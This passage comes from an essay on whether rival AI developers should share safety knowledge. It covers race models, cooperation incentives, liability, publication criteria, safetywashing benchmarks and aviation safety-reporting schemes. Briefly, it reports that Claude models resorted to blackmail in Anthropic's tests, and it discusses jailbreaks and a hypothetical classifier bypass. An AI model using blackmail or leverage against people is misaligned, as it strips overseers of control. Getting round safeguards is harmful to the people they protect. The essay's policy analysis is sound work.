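Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it is good enough to make a large difference. That advice is hard to follow because a developer would need to know how much risk its rivals are willing to take and how close they are to changing their minds. Waiting would also leave the rivals' existing customers without the safeguard. There is little reason to wait if a rival has already released the model, since the safeguard can no longer affect the decision to release it.

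*Notes on risk compensation* offers a possible example of risk compensation that has already happened in AI. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models more reliable and may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe which models those companies would have released without the technique.

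Some safety practices, such as adding a classifier, make a model safer to release, and a developer can use that added safety to take more risk. A test only shows how dangerous the model already is. If it reveals a danger that the developer had missed, the company has a reason to slow down. A reassuring result can also speed up a release, so the effect of a test depends on whether developers were too confident or too cautious to begin with.

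### Sharing in a crowded race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two companies that choose their speed at every moment, while safety research moves a safety threshold forward at a constant rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company passes the threshold. If the companies are level, they both pause when they are slightly past it but race when they are far beyond it. Racing remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can, at least when the danger grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold. Sharing would presumably speed up safety research across the industry, which in this model would help most while companies are still close to the threshold and willing to wait for safety to catch up.

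The number of companies also affects how they use what they receive. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models companies that each divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, more of the total goes into speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

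Giving every company more resources always brings the finish closer, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the number of companies is above or below that critical number. When there are few companies, extra resources can allow more safety work. A free safety practice resembles extra resources because the recipient can spend the money it saves on anything. Sharing should therefore work better when there are few developers than when there are many. It could also increase the number of developers by saving newcomers the cost of developing their own safeguards.

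Could companies use sharing to reward careful rivals? *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which companies copy whichever strategy is doing best. Unsafe companies save money and move $s$ times as fast as safe ones, but a disaster may wipe out everything they have gained. If the probability of such a disaster is between $1 - 1/s$ and $1 - 1/(3s)$, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would be better off with safe development. If ignoring safety makes a company 50 percent faster, the range is 33 to 78 percent.

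Copying the other company's last move doesn't help sustain sharing when the prize is so large that the winner will no longer need its partners' goodwill. The steel mills could expect future favors from each other.

In Han and colleagues' model, safe companies can slow down unsafe rivals, for example by refusing to share knowledge with them, or speed up safe rivals by exchanging knowledge and staff. A shared safety practice works as a reward only if it saves the recipient time. A tool that sorts thousands of test results overnight would do that, but a longer list of tests to run would not. Refusing to share a safety practice seems a poor punishment, since it barely slows a company that was going to ignore safety anyway and leaves the most dangerous developer with the worst safeguards.

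*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper, considers a more ambitious bargain between states, in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up the most dangerous kind of research. It finds that this can work where offering money can't. The leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard knows this in advance. Shared technology keeps the laggard strong enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks the deal. When the prize is large, the bargain can work only if the gap between the two is neither too big nor too small. Sharing a safety practice alone would not have the same effect, since it wouldn't help the laggard catch up.

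### Five factors that favor cooperation

Askell and colleagues offer a more general way to compare cases. They list five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development, and the same reasoning applies to sharing a practice. Let $a$ be what a company gains if both it and its rival share, $b$ if only it shares, $c$ if only the rival shares, and $d$ if neither does. If the company thinks its rival will share with probability $p$, it should share when

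$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d$$

If $a=6$, $b=-2$, $c=5$ and $d=0$, for example, the company should share only if it is more than 67 percent confident that its rival will. The table shows how that figure falls when only one payoff changes.

| Factor | What it means for sharing a practice | Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company expects its rival to share too | $p$ rises | 67% |
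| Shared upside | Both gain more when both share | $a$ from 6 to 7 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Sharing alone costs less | $b$ from −2 to −0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Taking without giving pays less | $c$ from 5 to 3 | 40% |
| Shared downside | Both lose more when nobody shares | $d$ from 0 to −1 | 50% |

Two companies have difficulty trusting each other when neither can observe the other's internal work. Askell and colleagues recommend sharing information step by step, so that neither company ever has much to gain by backing out. Two developers might begin by exchanging descriptions of their monitoring routines, then discuss recent failures only if the descriptions proved useful.

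Trust can also discourage sharing when one contribution is enough for everybody, because a company that is sure its rival will contribute has less reason to do so itself. The small developers waiting for the largest one to build the library of biology questions are in this position. High trust therefore helps exchanges in which each company has something different to offer much more than it helps create a common resource that one company could supply alone.

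Companies gain the most from sharing when they would otherwise duplicate each other's work. For example, five developers that each recruit biologists to write similar questions could write a much better set together. Companies gain less from sharing a routine that depends on one company's software, because each recipient would have to rebuild it.

A company's exposure depends on what else it reveals when it shares a practice. Askell and colleagues point out that research results, data and code can be hard to separate from product plans and technical infrastructure. A monitoring routine may show how many customers use a product and what they do with it, while a list of signs of account misuse reveals much less. Companies can therefore reduce their exposure with little effort by removing business details before sharing.

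A company gains most from taking without giving when the leading companies are close together, because a small saving might then decide who releases first. A club can reduce that gain by excluding members that contribute nothing. If taking is still worth more than mutual sharing ($c > a$), a company in a single exchange does better by withholding even if it is certain the other will share, so the companies need either repeated dealings or an outside penalty.

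Competing AI companies have a reason to share safety knowledge when they fear that all of them will suffer if they keep it to themselves. This fear is strongest where the same attack works on several companies' models. If a developer says nothing about an attack on its own model, it can expect the attacker to try its rivals next, and it can expect those rivals to stay silent when they are attacked first.

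### When closer competition makes sharing more valuable

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found circumstances in which competition encourages sharing. They modelled two companies that sell competing products, invest in computer security and decide how much to tell each other about breaches and defenses. In the model, good security attracts customers, but shared information may leak and do damage. Sharing was more valuable when buyers saw the two products as closer substitutes. More sharing also led to more investment in security, and vice versa, although a company might have been expected to rely on its partner's security work instead.

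A simplified version (without the leaks or the investment) shows how this can happen. Let each company's sales be

$$q_1 = a - p_1 + b\,p_2$$

where $p_1$ is its own price, $p_2$ is its rival's, and $b$ measures how readily customers switch. If production costs nothing, each company charges $a/(2-b)$ and earns $a^2/(2-b)^2$. Suppose that sharing security knowledge makes both products more attractive and lifts $a$ from 10 to 11. Each company gains 6.5 when $b$ is 0.2 but 14.6 when $b$ is 0.8.

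This result depends on how demand is modeled. In this version, a higher $b$ also increases total sales at any given price, which makes any improvement more profitable. Another standard assumption is that a company's price equals $a$ minus its own sales and minus $g$ times its rival's, so companies selling closer substitutes compete for much the same customers. Raising $a$ from 10 to 11 then increases each company's profit by 4.3 when $g$ is 0.2 but by only 1.6 when $g$ is 0.8, because competition removes most of the gain. Closer competition makes sharing more valuable only if companies can keep some of the extra money that customers are willing to pay.

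In Jeremy Stein's model, by contrast, close competition stopped companies from sharing ideas because those ideas were ways to cut costs. The companies in Gal-Or and Ghose's model share computer security information, which makes customers want both companies' products more. AI safety practices can cut costs or increase demand. A cheaper way to run a classifier is like Stein's cost-saving ideas. A defense against a well-publicized attack is more like shared security information, because hospitals and banks that had been avoiding AI products might start buying them.

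Competition probably encourages sharing most when buyers care about a risk and blame the whole industry for it. It gives companies little reason to share ways of preventing a rare catastrophe that customers ignore when choosing a model, even though sharing could prevent the most harm there.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

Companies in many industries could gain by cutting corners to release a product first. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, for example, don't all race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. The same pressures should reduce the safety tax in AI, because the more a company has to pay for accidents, the less it loses overall by preventing them.

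*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should encourage considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident. Such investment is often hard to distinguish from product improvement, since a model that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell. But the paper also argues that frontier developers neglect research into rare catastrophes, and points to a growing number of stories about rushed tests of dangerous capabilities. These stories are suggestive, but they can't show how much testing the companies would have done with less competition.

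When AI companies gain from visible safety, they are more eager to adopt rivals' good practices, but they also have more reason to keep their own private as selling points. A large customer can partly avoid this problem by asking every supplier for results on the same test. Developers then benefit from having a common test, while each keeps its methods for scoring well to itself.

An insurer that covers several developers has a clearer interest in sharing. It pays for an accident at any of them, so it gains when one client's safeguard spreads to the rest. It could lower premiums for developers that adopt the safeguard, which would offset part of the cost of adopting it, and could pay the developer that created it. An insurer that covers only one frontier developer has no such interest in the others.

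*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which companies invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. Well-designed private liability can still deter an unsafe release, because the leading company doesn't know how bad a failure might be. The same fault could cause a costly accident or an existential catastrophe, so the fear of paying for the accident also reduces the chance of the catastrophe. This argument is weaker for a company with few assets, which can't pay more than it owns and may therefore take too little account of the worst outcomes.

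Liability gives a rival more reason to want a safety practice than it gives the owner to share it, as in the example of the monitoring routine. A company might even share less about its own failures, for fear that an incident report would be used as evidence against it.

### Emissions tests and airline profits

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) used 28 million vehicle-emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State to study how competition affects safety checks when customers prefer lenient ones. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the fumes have no say in which garage a driver chooses. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which helps explain the leniency.

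The study has a very large sample, but Bennett and colleagues didn't assign competitors to garages at random, so areas with many garages may differ from other areas in ways that affect pass rates. Competition is a more convincing explanation because garages lost customers after failed tests, which gave them a business reason to be lenient.

The closest parallel in AI is an outside evaluator that a developer chooses and pays. If ten firms offer to test models for dangerous capabilities, a developer can return to the one whose verdicts cause the fewest delays. Classifiers are a looser parallel. Customers dislike having harmless questions blocked, while most of the harm from letting a dangerous one through would fall on others. Developers that share a strict classifier may therefore each quietly relax their own version to keep customers.

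Two differences limit the comparison. New York restricted the price of a test, so garages had fewer ways to compete other than leniency, whereas AI companies can compete on price and quality. Drivers also know right away whether their car has passed, while a business choosing a model may not know how strict its safeguards are. The study is good evidence that competition can weaken a check that customers dislike, but it is not direct evidence about whether companies share the method behind the check.

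In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied finances rather than competition, comparing the finances of 35 large American passenger airlines with their accident and incident records from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have higher accident and incident rates, and the link was strongest for smaller carriers. A struggling airline might put off maintenance or training, but this correlation doesn't show which kind of cut was responsible.

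Close rivals usually drive down each other's profits. If companies cut safety work when money is short, fierce competition would leave them with fewer practices to share and fewer staff to explain them. Smaller AI developers would then deserve the closest attention, as smaller airlines did.

But profit is a poor measure of an AI company's finances, because a developer that loses a lot of money can still have plenty to spend if investors expect it to win. For such a company, the financial pressure on safety may be greatest shortly before it needs new funding, when a delayed release could cost it billions. Airlines also had to meet federal safety rules throughout those three decades, so Rose was measuring differences above a legal minimum. Financial pressure can affect safety more where the law requires less of AI developers.

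Neither study measured sharing, so they only partially support the theory. The table below combines their findings with what the models imply for AI companies.

| Condition | Erodes sharing or its benefits | Supports sharing or its benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leaders | So small that a minor saving could decide who releases first | Large enough that sharing a practice won't change the order |
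| Number of developers | Many, each putting more into speed | Few, each able to see what the others contribute |
| Enmity | High, so companies share little and cut corners to win | Low, as long as recipients don't use the added safety to speed up |
| Size of the improvement | Small, in the hands of a careful company with room to go faster | Large, or in the hands of a company already at its performance limit |
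| Safety tax | High, with no reward for paying it | Low, or offset by cheaper insurance or more sales |
| Link to the product | The practice reveals product plans or customer data | The company can describe it without business details |
| Effect on customers | They dislike the safeguard and can easily find a looser one | They value the safeguard and distrust every supplier without it |
| Effect of shared knowledge on profits | Rivals compete the savings away | Demand grows and companies keep part of the gain |
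| Liability | The company pays little, or fears that its reports will be used against it | Rivals must pay for accidents and will trade for ways to prevent them |
| Finances | Money is short and a release can't wait | Safety staff have secure funding and time to help others |

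## Which safety knowledge can be published, and which needs restricted sharing?

A developer that decides to share a safety practice must also choose who gets it. Publication reaches everyone who could use it, including academics, small developers and companies abroad that belong to no industry body. It also reaches criminals, and the developer can't take it back. One policy for all safety knowledge would be a mistake, because publishing a safety framework carries very different risks from publishing a list of ways around a classifier.

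### Four tests

Before publishing an item, a developer can ask four questions:

1. Does it help an attacker?
2. Does it also raise capability, meaning what models can do in general?
3. Does it reveal commercial plans?
4. Does it lose its value once people know it?

How much a piece of safety knowledge helps attackers depends on what they already know. Repeating a textbook fact adds little danger, but collecting scattered public facts and confirming which of them work can add a lot. A weakness is also far more dangerous before developers have fixed it.

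Companies worry about capability gains that help their rivals, while the public has reason to worry about any that bring dangerous models closer. These concerns can lead to different decisions about what to publish. For example, a company loses little by publishing a training method that its main rivals already use, but publication could help dozens of other developers build models for which they have no safeguards.

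Commercial plans in a safety document give only the company a reason to keep it private. The company can often remove the plans and publish the rest.

Some knowledge is useful only while few people have it. Test questions become less useful once they enter training data, and so do signs of account misuse once attackers learn to avoid them. Published safety research might even change the models that train on it. The researcher Alex Turner uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for when a model trained on many claims about AIs misbehaving becomes more likely to misbehave. He suggests filtering the training data. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, he doesn't want worried researchers to stop sharing their views, and doubts that their silence would make a difference among the trillions of words a model trains on.

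If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the developer can usually remove sensitive details, delay publication, or share the work with a smaller audience instead of withholding it entirely.

### Applying the tests to six items

The table applies the tests to six kinds of safety knowledge. One is an interpretability tool, which is software for examining how a model arrives at its answers.

| Item | Helps an attacker? | Raises capability? | Reveals commercial plans? | Loses value once known? | Suitable audience |
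|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Very little | No | A little, if it hints at future models | No | Everyone |
| Evaluation method | Little | Sometimes | Little, without the scores | Somewhat, if developers train to pass | Everyone, apart from some techniques |
| Questions of a biological-risk test | Yes | Yes, as a target to train towards | Little | Yes | A few testers who keep them secret |
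| Record of safeguard failures | Yes, until the fix | Little | Sometimes | Partly, as attackers change methods | Affected developers first, others later |
| Interpretability tool | Little | Possibly | Little | No, it improves with use | Everyone, apart from some findings |
| Incident report | Depends on the detail | Rarely | Often | No | Everyone for a summary, peers or a government for the rest |

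A safety framework is the easiest item to publish, and outsiders can hold a company to its framework only if they can read it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that 13 more developers agreed to publish a framework under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Most evaluation methods can be published. The exception is techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Testers need them to find out how much harm the model could do, but they also work for ordinary users. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testers still use that instruction, and that some developers now build it into their products.

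The questions of a biological-risk test should stay within a small group because they could point an attacker to useful knowledge. Together with the answer key, they would also give anyone who wanted a harmful model a score to improve. The developer that holds the questions could test a rival's model without handing them over, by running the test in a closed environment and reporting only the score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such environments can keep test data private. Song and colleagues add that somebody has to maintain evaluation material as well as guard it, or developers will find ways to game it.

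A safeguard failure is usually best shared in confidence first and published after it is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer finds a way past its classifier that also works on three rivals' models, and that attackers have a 2 percent chance of finding it each week. If the developer says nothing and the rivals take a year to notice, the chance that attackers learn the method first is $1 - 0.98^{52}$, or 65 percent. If the developer tells the rivals in confidence and they need four weeks to fix the problem, the chance is about 8 percent, or 17 percent if there is also a one-in-ten risk of a leak. Publishing at once would give attackers the method for all four weeks. Once everyone has fixed the problem, publication is much safer and helps developers who weren't told. But a developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a failure in a freely available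 model may remain risky to publish for years.

Commercial concerns are strongest for incident reports. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a study in which staff at self-driving-car companies worried about revealing both their crash statistics and how they collected, stored and labelled data, which could show competitors how they built their models. The study proposed tiers of sharing, with safety-essential knowledge open to all and design insights kept private. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents the press never reported. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments should agree on what counts as an incident and who should receive which details.

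Avoiding embarrassment is a much worse reason to withhold safety knowledge. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could cut out the engine of a moving car and disable its airbags, according to a 2014 hearing memorandum that the same essay cites, but it did not recall the 2.5 million cars until ten years later. The company paid compensation on 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and forfeited $900 million to the US government.

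### Why safety and capability research overlap

A company can remove customer numbers from a report before sharing it, but it often can't separate a safety technique from the capabilities it adds. Training on human ratings, for example, began as a way to make models do what people intend. It also made them pleasant enough to sell as chatbots, and the income paid for research into more capable models. Improving capabilities also affects safety, since a more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes but can do more damage if a criminal uses it.

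Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the overlap. Their title is a word for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They began with 12 ordinary benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the scores of 26 chat models into a table $B$, after adjusting each benchmark to the same average and spread. They then looked for the weighting of the benchmarks, $PC_1$, along which the models differed most. Each model $i$ received one overall score:

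$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the chat models. Ren and colleagues then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks. They used a rank correlation, which is 100 percent if both tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −100 percent if one order is the reverse of the other. They counted anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

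| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions on long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
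| Resisting human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Lacking hazardous biological knowledge (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to general capability. One example shows how that can happen without anyone intending it. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Researchers often judge calibration by the Brier score, where lower is better. With $c$ for the model's stated confidence, $a$ for how often it is right at that confidence, and a bar for an average, the score has two parts:

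$$\text{Brier score} = \overline{(a-c)^2} + \overline{a(1-a)}$$

Only the first part measures calibration. A model that always claims 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A model that always claims to be certain and is right 95 percent of the time is overconfident, but its score of 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05 is much better. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only a 20.1 percent correlation between accuracy and calibration error alone.

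For a company deciding what to share, the low and negative correlations matter more than the high ones. If a problem shrinks as models improve, rivals will probably solve much of it without help. Jailbreaks and hazardous knowledge don't shrink in this way, so sharing should do more good there, but these are also subjects on which the details help attackers most.

The study is a limited guide to publication. It compared different models, so it doesn't show that any safety technique made a model more capable. Showing that would require comparing the same model with and without the technique. The study also used models from 2024, such as Llama 3, and the correlations may have changed since, especially where developers have trained against a specific fault. Work on the underlying problem has continued. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews safety benchmarks, and *What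 AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 AI benchmarks using two standard checks for psychological tests. The checks are whether a test agrees with other tests of the same trait and whether it differs from tests of other traits.

Interpretability is the most disputed case. A 2023 online post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supports the research but argues that before researchers understand models well enough to make them safe, they will stumble on ways to make them much more powerful. According to the post, the field probably wasn't close to that point in 2023 and still needed openness to grow, but researchers should later share their insights only within a network of people who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

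People disagree about whether anything like this has happened yet. One reply to the post knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from the same laboratory. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says that studying attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to each other, has led to numerous fundamental improvements. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions, because the second claim includes informal analysis by engineers who wouldn't call themselves interpretability researchers. *Interpretability externalities case study* discusses H3, a language-model design that some safety researchers feared was a capability advance that came from interpretability. One participant in that discussion thought the case should hardly change anyone's mind either way.

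Another reply to the 2023 post argues convincingly for treating tools and insights differently. If progress comes from one big idea, a small group can keep it secret with little loss. But tools improve because thousands of people use them, report problems and make small fixes. The writer would accept models arriving six months sooner if, five years on, everybody could look inside their models fairly easily. This suggests publishing interpretability tools by default and withholding only specific findings that would clearly make models more powerful.

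### The dispute over unpublished safety research

AI companies keep some of their safety research to themselves, but outsiders can't tell how much or why. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk was published, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met such pushback on several projects. All three could be right, because French-Owen was describing mainly practical work on problems such as abuse and manipulation, and people working on different subjects may meet different obstacles.

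*Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and six universities. It also noted that companies were keeping more findings internal. Outsiders can't count the papers a company never released, so publication counts don't settle which safety knowledge can be published and which needs restricted sharing.

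The case for publishing by default is that otherwise everyone else has to guess what a company knows. Academics may avoid an important problem because they assume a company is working on it, or spend a year on one that a company has already solved. A developer may release a model that a rival's unpublished method would have made safer. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in a safeguard, which matters a good deal when the company's own staff want to believe it works.

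*On closed-door AI safety research* also considers possible benefits of secrecy. Two teams that independently reach the same result make it more credible, and a company that has to build its own safety team may understand its safeguards better than one that copies them. That work also takes time away from developing more powerful models. These benefits seem small compared with the risk of leaving a known danger in a released model, and companies can still repeat published experiments.

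Publishing takes work, however. Suppose that writing a polished paper about a minor improvement takes eight weeks of researchers' time and saves each of four rivals one week. The paper takes twice as much time as it saves. A rough two-page note that takes two days and saves each rival half a week is clearly worthwhile. The essay therefore favors channels for sharing quick, uncertain results. A law requiring publication would be harder to get right, since companies might relabel safety research as capability research or do less safety research.

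Publishing bad news can also damage a company's reputation. When Anthropic reported that its Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests, one reader of the essay saw many news articles that vilified Claude, and felt that Anthropic had suffered for being the only company to publish such research. Other readers disagreed about why the coverage was so hostile. A company may also hide a safeguard that is too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the company wasn't using it. One former OpenAI employee said that the company's Superalignment team, a safety group later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. But a former policy researcher there said that policy work was much harder to publish if it described a problem without offering a solution. None of these reasons for secrecy falls under the public-interest tests, since the secrecy protects only the company.

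Restricted channels are for findings that competitors need but that would do harm if made public. The Frontier Model Forum runs one for its members. Managers who would never approve a press story about a problem may still approve telling a few rivals about it. But this confidentiality is also the main danger, because companies may use the channel to keep merely embarrassing findings from the public. To guard against this, a company could record which of the four tests each item failed and set a date to review it. Auditors bound by confidentiality could then check the list, as the essay proposes for unpublished safety research in general.

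Another problem with secrecy is that if only researchers who worry about powerful AI keep their insights private, the rest will publish freely and may move fastest. One person who replied to the 2023 post on interpretability feared that the leading systems would then come from teams who believe capable AI will automatically be safe. So a restricted channel is of limited use unless less worried developers also join it.

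### What hostile states could safely share

If rivals who deeply distrust each other can share a certain kind of safety knowledge, competing companies probably can too. Bucknall and colleagues looked for safety work that rival states could do together, with the United States and China as their main case. They assessed four areas of technical work by asking whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

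| Area | Advances AI everywhere? | Helps the rival more? | Exposes other secrets? | Creates openings for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to confirm claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Mostly unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possibly, if inspectors see hardware and security systems | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and best practices | No, on established topics | Very little | Avoidable with a careful choice of topic | Not directly, but a partner may bend the standard its own way |
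| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | Possibly, though the addition may be small | Possibly, but hard to hide on a shared system | Sometimes | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations: methods and tests | Unlikely to do so directly | Yes, through techniques that draw out performance | Depends on the subject | Little for shared questions, more for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas, but they don't advise against the other two and find easier topics within them. Rivals can compare tests for false or biased content without revealing what they know about weapons, and can work together on software for running tests without sharing their most sensitive methods. Letting the public inspect jointly built verification tools, and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw, would make flaws harder to hide.

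Rival states have cooperated on security while limiting what they reveal to each other. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, which were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI developer could similarly let a rival confirm that it had run a test without showing the rival the model.

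The ranking is based on reasoning about each area rather than data on what has gone wrong, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't compare the benefits. Protocols may rank well partly because they contain little new information. Song and colleagues are more hopeful about some risk evaluations, which they list among the areas of common interest to competitors.

The order could also be different when information is shared between companies rather than governments. Two developers in the same country can sign a confidentiality agreement that a court will enforce, which makes joint testing less risky than it would be between hostile governments. But product plans and techniques for improving performance need more protection from a rival company than from a government agency, because a rival can readily use them. Agreed procedures are still a sensible place to start, as long as no company can write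 them to suit its own product.

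## How did airlines and nuclear operators come to share safety knowledge?

Airlines and nuclear operators have shared confidential safety information for more than forty years, and each industry started doing so after an accident. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines flight hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their employer, but the industry had no way to pass the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

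The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened a reporting scheme in May 1975. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the scheme received no reports in six months. Pilots had reason to keep quiet because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. Their union said the reports had to go to somebody else and suggested NASA, which also does aviation research and, according to the FAA's *NASA Reporting*, has no regulatory or enforcement role. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA provided most of the money, and NASA guaranteed confidentiality.

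### From a report to a corrected chart

In 2023, ASRS learned of a hazard at a radio beacon called Gipper, where aircraft sometimes wait in a racetrack-shaped holding pattern. The pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the pattern, so a crew that followed its chart correctly could turn in a direction the controller didn't expect.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to such a report. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They may phone the sender to clear up a detail. They then return the strip of the form that carries the sender's name, as proof of filing, and remove anything else that could identify the sender. Eventually they destroy the original. In the Gipper case, NASA sent the FAA an anonymous notice. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy, told the Chicago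 control centre about it and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October.

NASA couldn't have ordered that correction. It can only warn an organisation that has the authority to act, and discuss the more serious cases with the FAA in a monthly call. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. Many of the other reports go into a public database that any airline can search.

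Two legal protections encourage people to report. First, a regulation reproduced by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The second is a waiver of penalties that can apply even if the FAA learns of a mistake in some other way. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

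The first protection removes a reason for pilots to stay silent, and the second gives them a reason to report. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity, and pilots seem to believe it, because monthly reports rose from about 400 in the early days to 8,841 in 2023. The increase doesn't mean that flying has become more dangerous, since the number of reports also depends on air traffic and people's willingness to report. Reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

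### Pooling data between airlines

Other hazards become visible only when somebody combines records from many flights. A pilot who gets a terrain warning while following a controller's instructions may dismiss it as a fluke. If crews from several airlines keep getting the warning in the same place, the instructions are probably at fault, but each airline sees only its own flights.

The FAA and the airlines therefore set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which pools pilots' reports and data from aircraft recorders after removing identifying details. By 2009 it had grown from seven airlines to 22 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). Each airline signed a data-exchange agreement. One attraction of joining was exclusive access to ASIAS's studies, an example of Olson's selective incentives.

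One of those studies, on terrain warnings, found problems with some minimum vectoring altitudes, the lowest heights to which a controller may direct an aircraft by radar. The findings went to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government and industry body that chooses safety measures for airlines and the FAA to carry out. CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018) describes how the FAA and ASIAS responded by developing a way to calculate these altitudes from a digital terrain map. Controllers could then stop sending aircraft so low that they set off the warnings.

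NASA can report a chart error directly to the office that draws the chart. Finding a problem that recurs across many flights requires pooled data, and addressing it requires a group that can agree on a remedy. Neither NASA nor CAST can force an airline to change, so airlines adopt CAST's measures voluntarily unless the FAA turns them into rules.

### How much did this reduce the risk?

CAST began in 1997 with the goal of cutting the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80 percent within ten years. By 2007 it reported a cut of 83 percent, according to *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site. SKYbrary attributes the fall to CAST's measures. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives the same percentage for 1998 to 2008 but also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

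The FAA's account is more believable. Airlines were replacing old aircraft anyway, and regulators were making safety equipment compulsory, so some of the fall would have happened without CAST. Fatal airline accidents are also so rare that one crash can greatly change a year's figures, so the choice of first and last year matters. ASIAS can't explain much of the fall, because it was still small when the decade ended. The record is good evidence that a competitive industry can become much safer while its members cooperate, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing.

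CAST next aimed to halve the risk again between 2010 and 2025. It has since become part of a broader US Aviation Safety Team.

### The collision near Washington

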